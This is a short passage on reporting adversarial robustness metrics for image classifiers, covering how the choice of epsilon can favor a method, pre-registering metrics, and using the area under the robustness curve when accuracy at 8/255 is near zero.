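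Authors who report a single metric can still choose settings that favor their method. In the experiments by Risse and colleagues, the rank of adversarial training depended on ε, so an author could have made it look like the best or the worst of the robust methods using adversarial accuracy alone. A better safeguard is to choose the main metric, norm and range of ε before training, and to report all the other measures whatever the results. A public benchmark such as RobustBench has fixed rules that settle these choices for everyone.

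Olivier and Raj would keep accuracy as the main benchmark for strong defences and use finer metrics during research. This division makes sense for adversarially trained networks, whose accuracy is well above zero.

When methods train only on clean data, accuracy at the usual limit of 8/255 is a poor main metric because of the floor effect: it is near zero for all of them. The area under the robustness curve up to a stated ε is a reasonable replacement, since it uses every margin up to that ε. Sparsity and accuracy under random noise can help explain a difference in area. The paper should still report accuracy at 8/255, so that readers don't mistake slightly larger margins for protection against attacks of that size.
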